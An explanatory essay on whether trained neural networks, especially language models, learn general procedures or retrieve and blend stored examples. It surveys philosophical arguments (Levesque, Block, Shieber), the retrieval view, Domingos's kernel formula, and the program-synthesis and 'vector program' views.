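# Do trained neural networks learn general procedures or look up stored examples?

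## What a lookup table is and what a general procedure is

A multiplication table from 1×1 to 12×12 holds 144 answers. It has no entry for 13×12, but a child who knows the school method can work it out by adding 26 (2×13) and 130 (10×13) to get 156. A teacher who asks only for products in the table cannot tell a child who recites from a child who calculates, because both give the same answers.

The same difficulty arises with artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots. Training adjusts a network's many internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. When the network answers a question correctly, it may have stored the answer, learned a method that also works on inputs outside those examples, or combined many narrow rules that each cover a few cases. Researchers disagree about the mixture of these. The mixture matters because it affects how well the network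 will handle unfamiliar questions.

A *lookup table* stores input-output pairs and produces an output only by finding the entry for the input. A *general procedure*, or algorithm, is a sequence of operations that computes the right output for a whole class of inputs, including inputs absent from training. Long multiplication, for example, works for every pair of whole numbers, although any real person or machine runs out of space to write the digits if the numbers are long enough. Philosophers dispute what justifies saying that a finite device follows such a rule at all.

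Hector Levesque's *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) compares a lookup table with a general procedure for addition. In his example, a person who cannot add is alone in a room, receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and must send back each sum with the help of a book. Book A is a lookup table. It has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on for all twenty numbers, with the sum printed at the last level. Book B is a pamphlet containing a general procedure. It starts with a 10×10 grid of the sums of two single digits. The first step is to read an entry from the grid, and the second uses that entry to add a digit to a three-digit running total. The third repeats the second down a column of twenty digits. The last works through the ten columns from right to left, writing down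 one digit of the answer each time and carrying the rest.

Levesque holds that someone who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if they never realise that the marks stand for numbers, while the reader of Book A only looks up sums. Book B also contains a table, so stored answers alone don't distinguish a general procedure from a lookup table. The difference is that Book B's hundred entries are reused for every column of every problem, while each entry in Book A serves only one problem.

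*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) says that a system memorises if its description has to grow with the number of answers it can give, and that it knows a subject if the description stays the same size while the number of answers grows without limit. For multiplication, a 10×10 table and a few carrying rules can be reused for numbers of any length. A 100×100 table adds 9,900 entries for products that the smaller table and the rules already give. An electronic adder built for numbers of a fixed length fails this strict criterion because longer numbers need more circuitry, even though the adder is right on every pair it accepts. Most people would still group the adder with the procedures. Its size grows in proportion to the number of digits, whereas a table of the same sums grows exponentially.

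### Between the table and the method

Many devices fall between Book A and Book B, and they differ in what they do with an input that nobody stored. A pure table has no entry for it, but a program usually has to return something, so it returns a guess. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) works this out for modular addition, in which sums wrap around as on a clock, here one with 113 hours, so that 112 + 3 comes to 2. A table that stores 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs and guesses at the other 8,939 gets about one in 113 of those guesses right, or 0.9 per cent.

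A nearest-example lookup returns the answer stored with the most similar input. If 13×12 is not stored and 12×12 is the closest match, it returns 144 instead of 156. This method works when similar inputs have the same answer, as photographs of cats all have the label "cat". In arithmetic, similar inputs seldom have the same answer, so the lookup is almost always wrong on problems it has not stored, though often close.

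*Interpolation* blends the answers of several stored neighbours. If someone rubs out 7×8, the average of 6×8 and 8×8 restores it exactly, because the products in a row rise in even steps. Squares rise unevenly: the average of 6² and 8² is 50, where 7² is 49, and the average of 5² and 9² is 53. The errors grow as the stored cases thin out. On the 113-hour clock the method breaks down completely at the point where the count starts again. There 60 + 52 gives 112 and 62 + 52 gives 1, which average to 56.5, and the right answer for 61 + 52 is 0. (Theorists of machine learning also use the word for a perfect fit to the training examples. In that sense, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates with the same task, a memoriser and a rule-learner both interpolate, and only the rule extends to the pairs left out.)

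The remaining case is a table with a rule attached. The LessWrong forum post *ruling out lookup tables* and its comments discuss a function that squares the last digit of a number. A short calculation isolates the digit, and a ten-entry table supplies the square. This combination is right for every whole number, so it counts as a general procedure with a table inside, like long multiplication. A table with a bad rule is not a general procedure. If the rule sends every input beyond the end of the table back to an existing row, the combination always returns an answer, but the answer is nearly always wrong.

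A lookup table can appear to follow a general rule when the experimenter's analysis supplies that rule. The experiment on the 113-hour clock also included a test of the table of 3,830 sums, which was blank for all other pairs. Averaging the table's outputs over all pairs with the same sum raised accuracy on the unseen pairs from chance to 100 per cent, because the blanks contributed nothing and the stored entries all gave the correct total. The averaging step already encoded which pairs belong together, which is a reason for care whenever researchers clean up a network's outputs before scoring them.

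*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) calls a network a "distributed lookup table" if it holds enough information about its training pairs to label them correctly but encodes no general rule.

### Block's machine that converses from a list

In principle, a lookup table can imitate much more than arithmetic. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used one to argue against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. That view grew out of Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

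Block notes that a typist can produce only finitely many different strings of sentences in an hour. A team goes through them and records on tape those that read as conversations in which at least one party talks sense. The judge then types a sentence, A. The machine finds the recorded strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge types C, and the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. This continues until the hour is up. A variant avoids recording the same openings repeatedly by storing the conversations as a branching tree, with one reply for each thing the judge might say at each point.

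Such a machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, someone on the team thought of that pun. He compares it to Jones, who plays superb chess against two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, so two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation and only one of them be intelligent.

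Block excludes only one kind of process, searching a stored list, and he admits that he cannot say exactly what "richness" of processing the list-searcher lacks. He allows that Martians whose inner workings were quite different from humans' could be as intelligent as people. He also thinks that a machine equipped with general principles of learning and problem-solving would have intelligence of its own, not just its designers'.

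The table would also be impossibly large. Choi calculates its size for a modest case, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and conversations of 100 words. Each of the 100 places can hold any of the 10,000 words, so there are 10,000^100 possible conversations. The table therefore needs 10^400 entries, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Scott Aaronson (2011) made the generous assumption that two people exchange at most 10^20 bits before one decides that the other is conscious. A table that lists every possible history of such a conversation, with the next reply beside it, is then finite, and a computer can in principle consult any finite table. So passing Turing's test is not beyond computation as such. But the table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. In Choi's example, each extra word multiplies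 the number of entries by 10,000. A sceptic who thinks that machines cannot converse therefore has to claim that no program much smaller than the table would work. Aaronson saw no compelling evidence for that claim and little hope of proving it.

Block had anticipated the complaint about size. His machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, accepts that the machine is logically possible and asks what a judge could learn about one that has to fit inside the universe. He rounds an estimate of the universe's information capacity up from 10^120 bits to 10^200. The storage a memorising machine needs doubles with every further bit of conversation, so even that capacity runs out after about 670 bits. English carries roughly one bit per letter, so this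 is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Shieber's later calculations, for *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), put the limit at about 37 seconds, or 27 once the time signals take to cross the machine's storage is included. A machine could still get through one conversation by luck, but the chance of it getting through many randomly chosen ones by luck shrinks exponentially with their number.

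Shieber's argument doesn't refute Block's point about the concept, but it greatly weakens that point as an objection to any actual machine. It applies easily to language models, which have between 10^10 and 10^12 adjustable numbers according to Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). None of them can contain a reply to every possible conversation. This rules out only the complete table, though. Models train on trillions of words and word fragments, and experiments have shown that networks can memorise millions of examples with randomly assigned labels, where there is no rule to find. A model might therefore store a large part of the table and fill the gaps by blending. The size test in *ruling out lookup tables* has the same limit. A program of a million bits that gives correct and distinct answers to some 31,500 distinct inputs is too small to be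 a table of them, but we can't tell from its size what it does instead. Millière and Buckner propose treating Block's machine as a null hypothesis, the default explanation that evidence has to rule out, and they expect much of that evidence to come from inside the networks.

### The parts of a network and the ways to test them

Most of the networks in this debate are *transformers*, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as *tokens*, which may be whole words or pieces of words. GPT-4 receives "metaphysics" as "met", "aph" and "ysics". GPT-3 received 940 as a single token and 941 as two, "9" and "41", which makes methods like column addition awkward.

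The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has several *attention heads* and one *feed-forward layer*, or MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. At each position in the text, an attention head scores the tokens up to that point and brings in information from the high-scoring ones. A head might connect "it" with the noun it refers to. The MLP layer then processes each position separately. It is made of *neurons*. Each neuron adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and passes the total through a simple fixed function, so that some inputs make it active and others leave it near zero. At the end, the network converts its last vector into a probability for every token that could come next.

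The *weights* are the adjustable numbers that determine what each head and neuron does. They start out random. During *training*, the network predicts the next token of a passage, and the training program compares the prediction with the real token and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This repeats over an enormous amount of text. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, and only the activity in the heads and neurons changes from one input to the next. Training adjusts the weights only to improve predictions, and doesn't specify whether the network should make them with a lookup table or a general procedure.

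The simplest way to tell the two apart is *held-out testing*, in which researchers keep some cases of a task out of training and score the network on those. If the training text contains the test questions, the network can score well by looking up the answers. On a small task such as modular addition, researchers can list every pair of numbers and know exactly which ones were in training. That is close to impossible with text from the internet, so researchers build artificial tasks. Millière and Buckner describe one called SCAN, in which a network turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The test commands combine familiar words in new ways or call for longer sequences than any in training. Early networks did far worse on these than on the training commands, but many later transformers have reached good or perfect scores, some of them with altered designs or extra training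 data.

The choice of which cases to hold out matters a good deal. Cases held out at random usually have stored neighbours on every side, so interpolation may handle them well. Sequences longer, or numbers larger, than any stored have stored neighbours on one side only, or none close by.

Test scores reveal little about how a network produces its answers, so researchers also interfere with the network while it runs. In *ablation*, the experimenter replaces the output of a head or a neuron with zero, or with its average over many inputs, leaves the rest of the network unchanged and measures what the network can no longer do. If removing one head ruins addition but not spelling, addition depends on that head. An ablation without effect does not prove that the part was unused, because another part may take over its work. Replacing an output with zero can also disrupt processes in which the part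 plays no special role, if zero is far from the part's normal output.

*Patching* replaces a part's activity with its activity from another input. Suppose a network can add both 47 + 25, where the units digits produce a carry, and 41 + 25, where they do not. The experimenter records one part's activity during the first sum and inserts it at the same place during the second. If the output changes from 66 to 76, that part appears to hold a carry that the rest of the network uses. A network that stored whole answers would have no separate carry to move, so the same swap would give either 72, the stored answer to the first sum, or nonsense. One swap can come out right by accident, so researchers repeat it over many pairs of inputs, preferably including some that were not in the training data. They call the subset of parts that carries out a behaviour its *circuit*.

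## The view that models retrieve and blend stored examples

On the retrieval view, a model answers by finding stored training examples that resemble the prompt and blending them into a reply. People who take this view don't claim that models look up whole replies, since no model can hold Block's complete table of conversations. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, calls language models "n-gram models on steroids" in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024).

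An *n-gram model* predicts the next token from the n−1 tokens before it. A 3-gram model counts which words followed each pair of words in its training text. If "sat" came next in 30 of the 40 places where "the cat" occurred, the model gives "sat" a probability of three quarters. Kambhampati estimates that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, was roughly a 3,001-gram model. Nobody could build that model by counting, because there are far too many possible contexts, as there are entries in Block's table, and almost every long prompt is new. The "steroids" must therefore include some way of treating a new context like old ones, and the dispute is about how it works.

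Kambhampati calls this *approximate retrieval*. A database returns the exact record that someone stored, while a language model rebuilds text word by word from probabilities and so mixes material from many sources. He argues that this makes the model good at producing ideas, but also leads it to invent facts and makes it unreliable at repeating stored text exactly. He compares the difficulty of spotting approximate retrieval to the problem an interviewer faces when asking why manhole covers are round. The question once tested analytical skill, but now it mostly shows whether the candidate has studied a book of interview questions.

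Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, formalizes the n-gram comparison by describing a language model as a Markov kernel, a function that assigns to each context of limited length a probability for every possible next token. In his view, what looks like reasoning is a set of regularities learned from the training text, because nothing in training enforces logic. But a pocket calculator also fits the definition if it reads a sum of limited length and gives the correct next digit a probability of 1. The definition specifies only which outputs follow from which inputs, so it leaves open whether the model uses a table or a procedure to produce them.

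### Reasoning models

Since 2024, companies have sold models with a reasoning mode, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025), in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, extend the retrieval view to these models. In a common form of training, the model writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. They describe this as "iteratively compiling reasoning into retrieval", since the checker's feedback improves the model's first guesses. The method needs a base model that already gets some attempts right. They argue that it also has to be repeated for larger problems, because a model trained on multiplying numbers of one length soon guesses badly at greater lengths. They left open whether reasoning models had moved beyond approximate retrieval.

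In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati places these models "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He says that "most of the time they probably are not learning the algorithm". He compares the steps they write out to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter.

Kambhampati and colleagues have some evidence that the steps a model writes out need not be the method by which it finds its answer. They trained small transformers to find paths through mazes, using examples that included the steps of a search algorithm. In some runs they swapped the steps between mazes, so that the steps no longer fitted the problem. Accuracy stayed high when all the steps were swapped, and dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped steps. The network might still run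 a procedure internally that its text doesn't describe.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company's model "is reasoning like a human would". In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, an open question about how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. It had no stored solution to retrieve. Kambhampati attributes progress in mathematics and programming to models imitating the many worked steps in their training data and combining them into a result that someone can check. This is a large concession, because a model that stores and recombines steps, and not just answers, is close to the one described by the AI researcher François Chollet, who thinks that models store many small programs.

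### Room to memorise

One argument for the retrieval view is that networks have enough room to store their training data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this with CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They replaced every training label with a random one, so a frog might be labelled "truck". A network with 1.6 million weights learned all the random labels, but it classified 9.78 per cent of new photographs correctly, about the same as guessing. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, another network learned 95.2 per cent of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes. Training took only slightly longer than with the true labels, and networks could also learn labels for images of pure noise.

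Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any set of labels for n examples of d numbers each. Such a network can therefore act as a lookup table for its training examples.

The same CIFAR10 network, trained with the same settings on the true labels, also fitted its training photographs perfectly, but it then classified 85.75 per cent of new ones correctly. The random-label experiment shows that a network can memorise when there is nothing else to learn, but not that it does so when there is a pattern. When only some of the labels were random, the network memorised the wrong ones and still learned enough of the real pattern to classify new photographs, though its accuracy fell as the share of random labels rose.

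As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, the experiments rule out the idea that networks generalise because they can only represent simple functions. Such networks would be bad at fitting random labels, but real networks are good at it. Something else has to explain their success on new photographs, and storage capacity alone doesn't. Even fitting random labels involves more than storage. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained first on random labels and then on fresh images. The earlier training sometimes helped, because the network had learned properties of the images themselves, and sometimes hurt, because its later layers had become too specialised.

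### Feed-forward layers as memories

A second argument comes from the structure of transformers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, read each neuron in an MLP layer as a memory with two parts. The neuron's incoming weights are a *key*, k, which determines the inputs that activate it. Its outgoing weights are a *value*, v, which the neuron adds to the layer's output. For an input x, the layer computes

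FF(x) = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where x · kᵢ measures how well the input matches key i, f turns negative scores into zero, and Σ means adding up over all the neurons.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021) examines a language model with 16 layers and 4,096 memories in each. Each memory has a key that certain text activates. For 160 randomly chosen keys, the researchers collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most, and graduate students found at least one pattern in the text for every key. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to text about television shows. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds such memories almost as easy to interpret as the features that researchers extract with sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained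 to separate a model's activity into readable parts.

Geva and colleagues then turned each value into a prediction of the next word. In the upper layers, this prediction matched the word that followed the key's strongest example up to 3.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.0004 per cent expected by chance. In the first ten layers, the match rate was close to zero.

These memories differ from entries in a lookup table. A key that responds to any text about television stores a category rather than a single example. A typical input also activated hundreds of memories in each layer, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every memory in it. The exceptions often involved common words such as "the" or very short inputs, which suggests that the model stores some frequent continuations directly.

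Every layer of this type has keys and values, whatever it computes. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, describe one with two neurons. The keys are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and both values are 1. For two binary digits u and v, it computes max(0, u − v) + max(0, v − u), which is 0 if the digits are equal and 1 if they differ. This is addition modulo 2. Seven of these stages in sequence compute whether a string of 128 binary digits contains an odd number of 1s. Each stage is a key-value memory with two entries, and together they carry out a general procedure.

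### Domingos's formula

The most ambitious argument concerns all networks that learn by *gradient descent*, the step-by-step adjustment of weights to reduce error. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) shows that any linear layer trained in this way can be rewritten as a key-value memory of its training examples. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, makes a similar claim about whole models. A *kernel machine* is a method that stores training examples and answers a new question by comparing it with each of them. Domingos derives that a trained model's output y for an input x is approximately

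y = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

Here xᵢ is the i-th training example, K(x, xᵢ) measures how similar x and xᵢ are under the model, aᵢ is the weight given to xᵢ, and b is the model's output for x before training.

The derivation starts from the *gradient* of the network's output, a list of numbers showing how much the output would change if each weight rose slightly. At each training step, every example pushes the weights in the direction that reduces its own error. With the usual squared-error measure, the push is the example's error times its gradient. A push from xᵢ also changes the output for x, by an amount that depends on how closely their gradients agree. This agreement is measured by the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. When the outputs for two inputs depend on the same weights, correcting one output also changes the other.

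The final output is therefore the initial output plus all the changes from the pushes. K(x, xᵢ) is the agreement between the two gradients, summed over the path the weights took in training. The weight aᵢ is the average correction for example i, weighted toward the moments when its gradient agreed most with that of x. Domingos concludes that a network's weights are "a superposition of the training examples", and that deep learning "simply memorizes the data".

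The formula is exact only for infinitely small training steps. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extend it to realistic step sizes and common training methods, where it holds for the average output with a small error. They too interpret prediction as "kernel-weighted retrieval". The mathematics is sound, so the question is whether a model that fits the formula could still have learned a general procedure, even if its predictions can be described as retrieval.

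A model's output can be a weighted sum of similarities to stored examples even when the model has learned a general procedure. Suppose a model multiplies each of two numbers by its own weight and adds the results. Both weights start at 0, and the model trains on (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with the answer 1. Training raises both weights to 1, after which the model adds any two numbers correctly. The model's gradient at any input is the input itself, so the agreement between (47, 25) and (1, 0) is 47, and between (47, 25) and (0, 1) it is 25. Each example's corrections total 1 over training. The formula multiplies each agreement by that total and adds the results, giving 1 × 47 + 1 × 25 = 72, the correct sum. Courtois and colleagues show that the formula is exact for all linear models of this type, even with training steps of ordinary size.

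An ordinary kernel machine has one fixed weight for each example, but Domingos acknowledges that his aᵢ and b depend on the input x. This also weakens the comparison, because a sum of this form can fit almost any function if its weights can change with every input. We can therefore infer little about the network's method from the form alone. Courtois and colleagues find the dependence hard to interpret and avoid it by not averaging the corrections over training. Their weights do not depend on x, but the output becomes a sum over every training step, each with its own measure of similarity.

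The designer of an ordinary kernel machine usually chooses the similarity measure K in advance, for instance as closeness between two images, but a network's K depends on weights shaped by the training data. In small experiments, Guo and colleagues found that K changed during training until it grouped inputs by class. A measure that has learned the right groups can accomplish most of what a rule would, as the averaging step did for the table of sums on the 113-hour clock. Domingos replies that training only selects from features the network's design already provides, but those features may include the ones a general procedure needs.

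Courtois and colleagues also tested networks directly. In one task, the network had to determine whether the middle of a 64-digit string lay inside a shape whose ends were marked by two 1s. Copying the answer of the nearest stored string doesn't work, because equally close strings can have different answers. After training on 1,024 strings, the network got all 2,016 possible strings right, so it had learned an exact method. It was trained by plain gradient descent, the case that Domingos's formula covers. In a harder version, a larger network filled in the outlines of shapes in pictures almost perfectly but failed on a more intricate shape than any in training. Courtois and colleagues take that failure as support for Domingos. But the formula also holds for the network that succeeded, so it can't by itself explain why the other one failed.

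### What the view predicts

The retrieval view is easier to test through its predictions. If models blend stored examples, they should be more accurate on tasks that are more common in the training text, and their accuracy should drop sharply when someone alters a task so that the stored examples no longer match.

Kambhampati tested the second prediction with Blocks World, a standard planning puzzle about stacking blocks. His group replaced the names of the objects and actions with unrelated words without changing the logic. This change does not affect conventional planning programs. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 ordinary problems and one of the 600 disguised ones. The reasoning model o1-preview solved 587 ordinary problems and 317 disguised ones. Both drops fit the prediction, but the 317 successes are hard to explain if the model could only match familiar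 words, so it must have responded to something about the structure of the problem. Højer proposes a finer measure that rewords a prompt without changing its logic and records how far the probabilities for the next token shift.

The prediction about common tasks is less decisive, because a model that learns procedures would also learn them better for tasks that appear often in its training data. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to know which training documents an answer depends on.

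Current models do retrieve some facts. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026) reports that leading models reproduce published measurements of molecules digit by digit, and that a higher reasoning setting helps them do so. For one set of measurements, only a few models did this, and only at high settings. The effect fits Kambhampati's comparison of model reasoning with mumbling to jog one's memory, although its cause is still unknown.

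*Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2025) finds that the same reasoning models use both retrieval and reasoning. Models trained to imitate another model's answers relied more on retrieval, while larger models and those trained by reward for correct answers relied more on their written reasoning. This is some evidence against the idea that reward training turns reasoning into retrieval. Kambhampati could still answer that the models retrieve the written steps too, and testing whether an answer depends on those steps can't show where they came from.

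## The views that models hold general procedures or many narrow ones

People who hold the general-procedure view start from how much storage each solution needs. The 113-hour clock has 12,769 possible sums, and each answer takes about 6.8 bits to record, so a full table takes about 87,000 bits. In Python, the expression (a + b) % 113 gives every one of those answers in 13 characters, or 104 bits. A computer also needs Python itself to run the expression, but Python takes up the same space for a clock of any size, while the table grows roughly with the square of the number of hours. If training favours solutions that need less storage, it should favour the general procedure over the table.

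### Learning as a search for short programs

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff turned the preference for short descriptions into a general theory of prediction, now called Solomonoff induction. His ideal learner considers every computer program as a possible source of the data. A program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The learner drops the programs that the data contradict and predicts by a weighted vote of the rest. For the 3,830 clock sums from the earlier example, a list of the answers takes about 26,000 bits. Both the list and the 104-bit expression fit the data, but the expression starts with roughly 2^26,000 times as much weight, so the list has almost no influence on the next prediction.

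This learner has a guarantee that holds for data from any source. The vote includes every rival predictor that a computer could run, so it gives the data at least 2^−ℓ times the probability that an ℓ-bit rival gives. If error is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the data, the learner's total error exceeds the rival's by at most ℓ, however much data there is. No computer can do the full calculation, and even approximations take exponential time.

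*Program synthesis* means searching through possible programs for one that fits the data. In a LessWrong post, *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026), Zach Furman proposes that training a neural network is a workable substitute for this search. He does not present the idea as his own, and says many researchers at leading AI companies hold some version of it.

Furman uses "program" to mean a solution built from simple pieces, each of which takes only a few inputs. A single piece that took all the inputs at once would be a lookup table. The stages that checked 128 binary digits for an odd number of 1s worked this way. A single table for that task would need 2^128 rows, while 127 pieces that each combine two digits through a four-row table need only 508 rows in total. Every network consists of small pieces, but Furman claims that training arranges them into a program, much as an engineer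 configures a chip of generic logic components into a particular circuit.

His clearest evidence comes from small networks that learn modular addition. He also uses InceptionV1, a larger network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. Chris Olah and colleagues traced the connections between its neurons in 2020 and found that a neuron for cars draws on neurons for wheels, windows and car bodies. In earlier layers, the same edge detectors help detect wheels, faces and buildings. Similar reuse made Levesque's Book B much shorter than Book A. But a car detector still recognises only cars, so the finding is better evidence for shared parts than for a general procedure.

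Furman's other arguments are indirect. One is that networks would need far too many weights if the functions they learned had no special structure. A 1989 theorem by DeVore, Howard and Micchelli shows that methods that can approximate any smooth function of d inputs to within an error ε need at least about ε^(−d/r) adjustable numbers, where r measures the smoothness of the functions. With r = 1 and an error of 0.1, that is about ten billion numbers for ten inputs and 10^20 for twenty. A photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about a million inputs, yet networks of practical size classify photographs well, so the functions they learn must have some special structure. Furman thinks the structure is that they break down into steps and parts. He admits that the theorem doesn't show this, but he points out that some step-by-step functions need exponentially more neurons in a shallow network than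 in a deep one.

He also applies the hypothesis to the random-label experiment. He argues that the same network finds a pattern in real labels because they have a short explanation, and has to build a table for random labels because they have none. The experiment fits the hypothesis, but looking up the nearest stored example would produce the same difference, because similar photographs tend to share real labels and not random ones.

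### Whether training finds the short method

The standard objection is that gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the short method. Solomonoff's learner prefers short programs by definition, whereas gradient descent reduces error, and a table and a procedure that both fit the training examples have the same error. They also use the same number of weights, because the network's size is fixed. In the modular addition experiments, the extra push toward the procedure comes from *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights that the experimenters add to the error. Furman accepts that nobody knows how far this explanation extends to other networks.

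Finding a good program efficiently is also difficult. Changing a single operation in a program can change everything it does, so a search through programs normally has to try an enormous number of them. Gradient descent only follows the slope at its current position, and it is not obvious why that should lead to a good program.

Furman replies, in an argument he calls speculative, that the design of networks may place related programs close together. If programs that share parts are neighbours, and simple programs lie on the way to complex ones, gradient descent can build a program piece by piece. He sees a clue in neurons that never become active. They have no effect on the output, so a network with many of them behaves like a smaller network. Small changes to the weights could bring such neurons into use, adding a part to the program.

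It is not yet clear exactly what it means for a set of weights to contain a program. Weights change smoothly, so there is no obvious point at which a network that holds a table becomes one that holds a method. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a theory of training is emerging. But so far, researchers have observed the preference for short methods in particular networks, and no theorem shows that training in general has it.

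Experimenters can also build in a preference for short descriptions. *ARC Prize 2025 Results & Analysis* (ARC Prize, 2025) describes CompressARC, a system by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu that attempts puzzles from ARC-AGI, a test designed by Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. CompressARC has only 76,000 weights, which start at random values, and it uses gradient descent to find the shortest description of the puzzle in front of it. It solves about a fifth of one set of puzzles without training on any puzzle but the one it is solving. Gradient descent can evidently find short rules when the training objective rewards short descriptions, but language-model training rewards them much less directly.

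Critics of Furman's hypothesis also point out that researchers seldom find clean procedures inside large networks. He answers with a 2017 study by Jonas and Kording, who applied the methods of neuroscience to the chip from an Atari games machine. They switched off individual transistors and observed the effect on the games. They learned little about how the chip worked, even though it was certainly running programs. The comparison weakens the critics' argument but doesn't show that networks contain programs. It also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because its defenders can blame any failed search on the tools.

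### Goldstein and Levinstein on memorisation

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, use the evidence for general methods to defend the claim that language models represent the world. Training rewards a model only for predicting the next word, but they argue that representing the world may be an efficient way to do that. Some grasp of physics, for example, would help a model predict the text of physics books. This resembles the compression argument, since a few physical laws can account for many sentences.

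They then consider what they call the memorisation challenge, which is related to the retrieval view. It holds that if stored answers and shallow shortcuts explain a model's replies, there is no need to suppose that the model reasons. Some philosophers hold that a state can represent a thing by carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire, and a memoriser could meet that condition. The challenge therefore threatens claims about representation only under stricter theories, which require reasoning or a robust model of the world.

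Goldstein and Levinstein argue that networks do more than memorise. They cite modular addition, where a network first stores the training sums, then learns a general algorithm and finally removes the stored sums. They also cite a 2022 experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Li's team left all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, and the network did equally well on those games. The team could also tell from the network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

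These results are strong evidence against a lookup table, but the Othello result doesn't show whether the network learned a general procedure or a set of narrow rules. Whether a move is legal depends on the lines of discs running out from its square, and the same short lines can occur after any opening. A network with a separate rule for each line could therefore pass the test without having a single method for the whole board.

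Both networks also learned only one small task, while the question is about ChatGPT. For a large model, Goldstein and Levinstein cite a test of GPT-3 by Patel and Pavlick. After examples of "north" and "east" on a grid, the model could answer questions about "south" and "west". It also handled rotated grids, where memorised directions should not have helped.

### Chollet's store of programs

On the narrow-procedures view, a model holds many small methods, each of which works in a limited range. François Chollet gives the best-known version in *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (2023). He starts from word2vec, a 2013 model that gave each word a vector and placed words that occur together near each other. This made a kind of arithmetic possible. The vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", is close to the one for "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" is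 in effect a tiny program for turning male nouns into female ones, although nobody trained the model to produce it.

Chollet thinks that language models contain millions of far more complex programs of this type, which he calls "vector programs". He describes a model as a database of them and a prompt as a search query. In "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare", the words "rewrite" and "in the style of" locate a program, while "Shakespeare" and the poem are its inputs. The database holds programs as well as facts, and a program can run on a poem that was never in the training text.

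The database is also continuous. A slightly different prompt leads to a slightly different program, and a prompt that falls between two programs can get a blend of them. How well blending works depends on the task. Suppose a model can add in base 10 and base 8, and tries to add in base 9 by averaging the two answers. For 7 + 5, the two programs give 12 and 14, which average to 13, the correct answer in base 9. For 4 + 4, they give 8 and 10, which average to 9, and base 9 has no digit 9. This is a crude version of Chollet's idea, but it shows why he expects only *local generalisation*, meaning success on tasks close to the ones the model already has programs for.

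Chollet has compared models to a pupil who memorised the steps for solving ax + b = c. The pupil can solve 3x + 5 = 2 without having seen it, but Chollet still counts this as memorisation because the pupil retrieved a template. A pupil who knew only the four operations of arithmetic and worked out the steps unaided would have built a new program. He held that language models could not do this on their own.

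Yet a template that solves every equation of that form is a general procedure, just as Book B is. The disagreement is over which numbers the model's version of the template works for. Chollet thinks training fits it to the examples by interpolation, so it works near them and fails further away. Someone who holds the general-procedure view expects it to work for any numbers. Both views can therefore be right about the same model, for different tasks.

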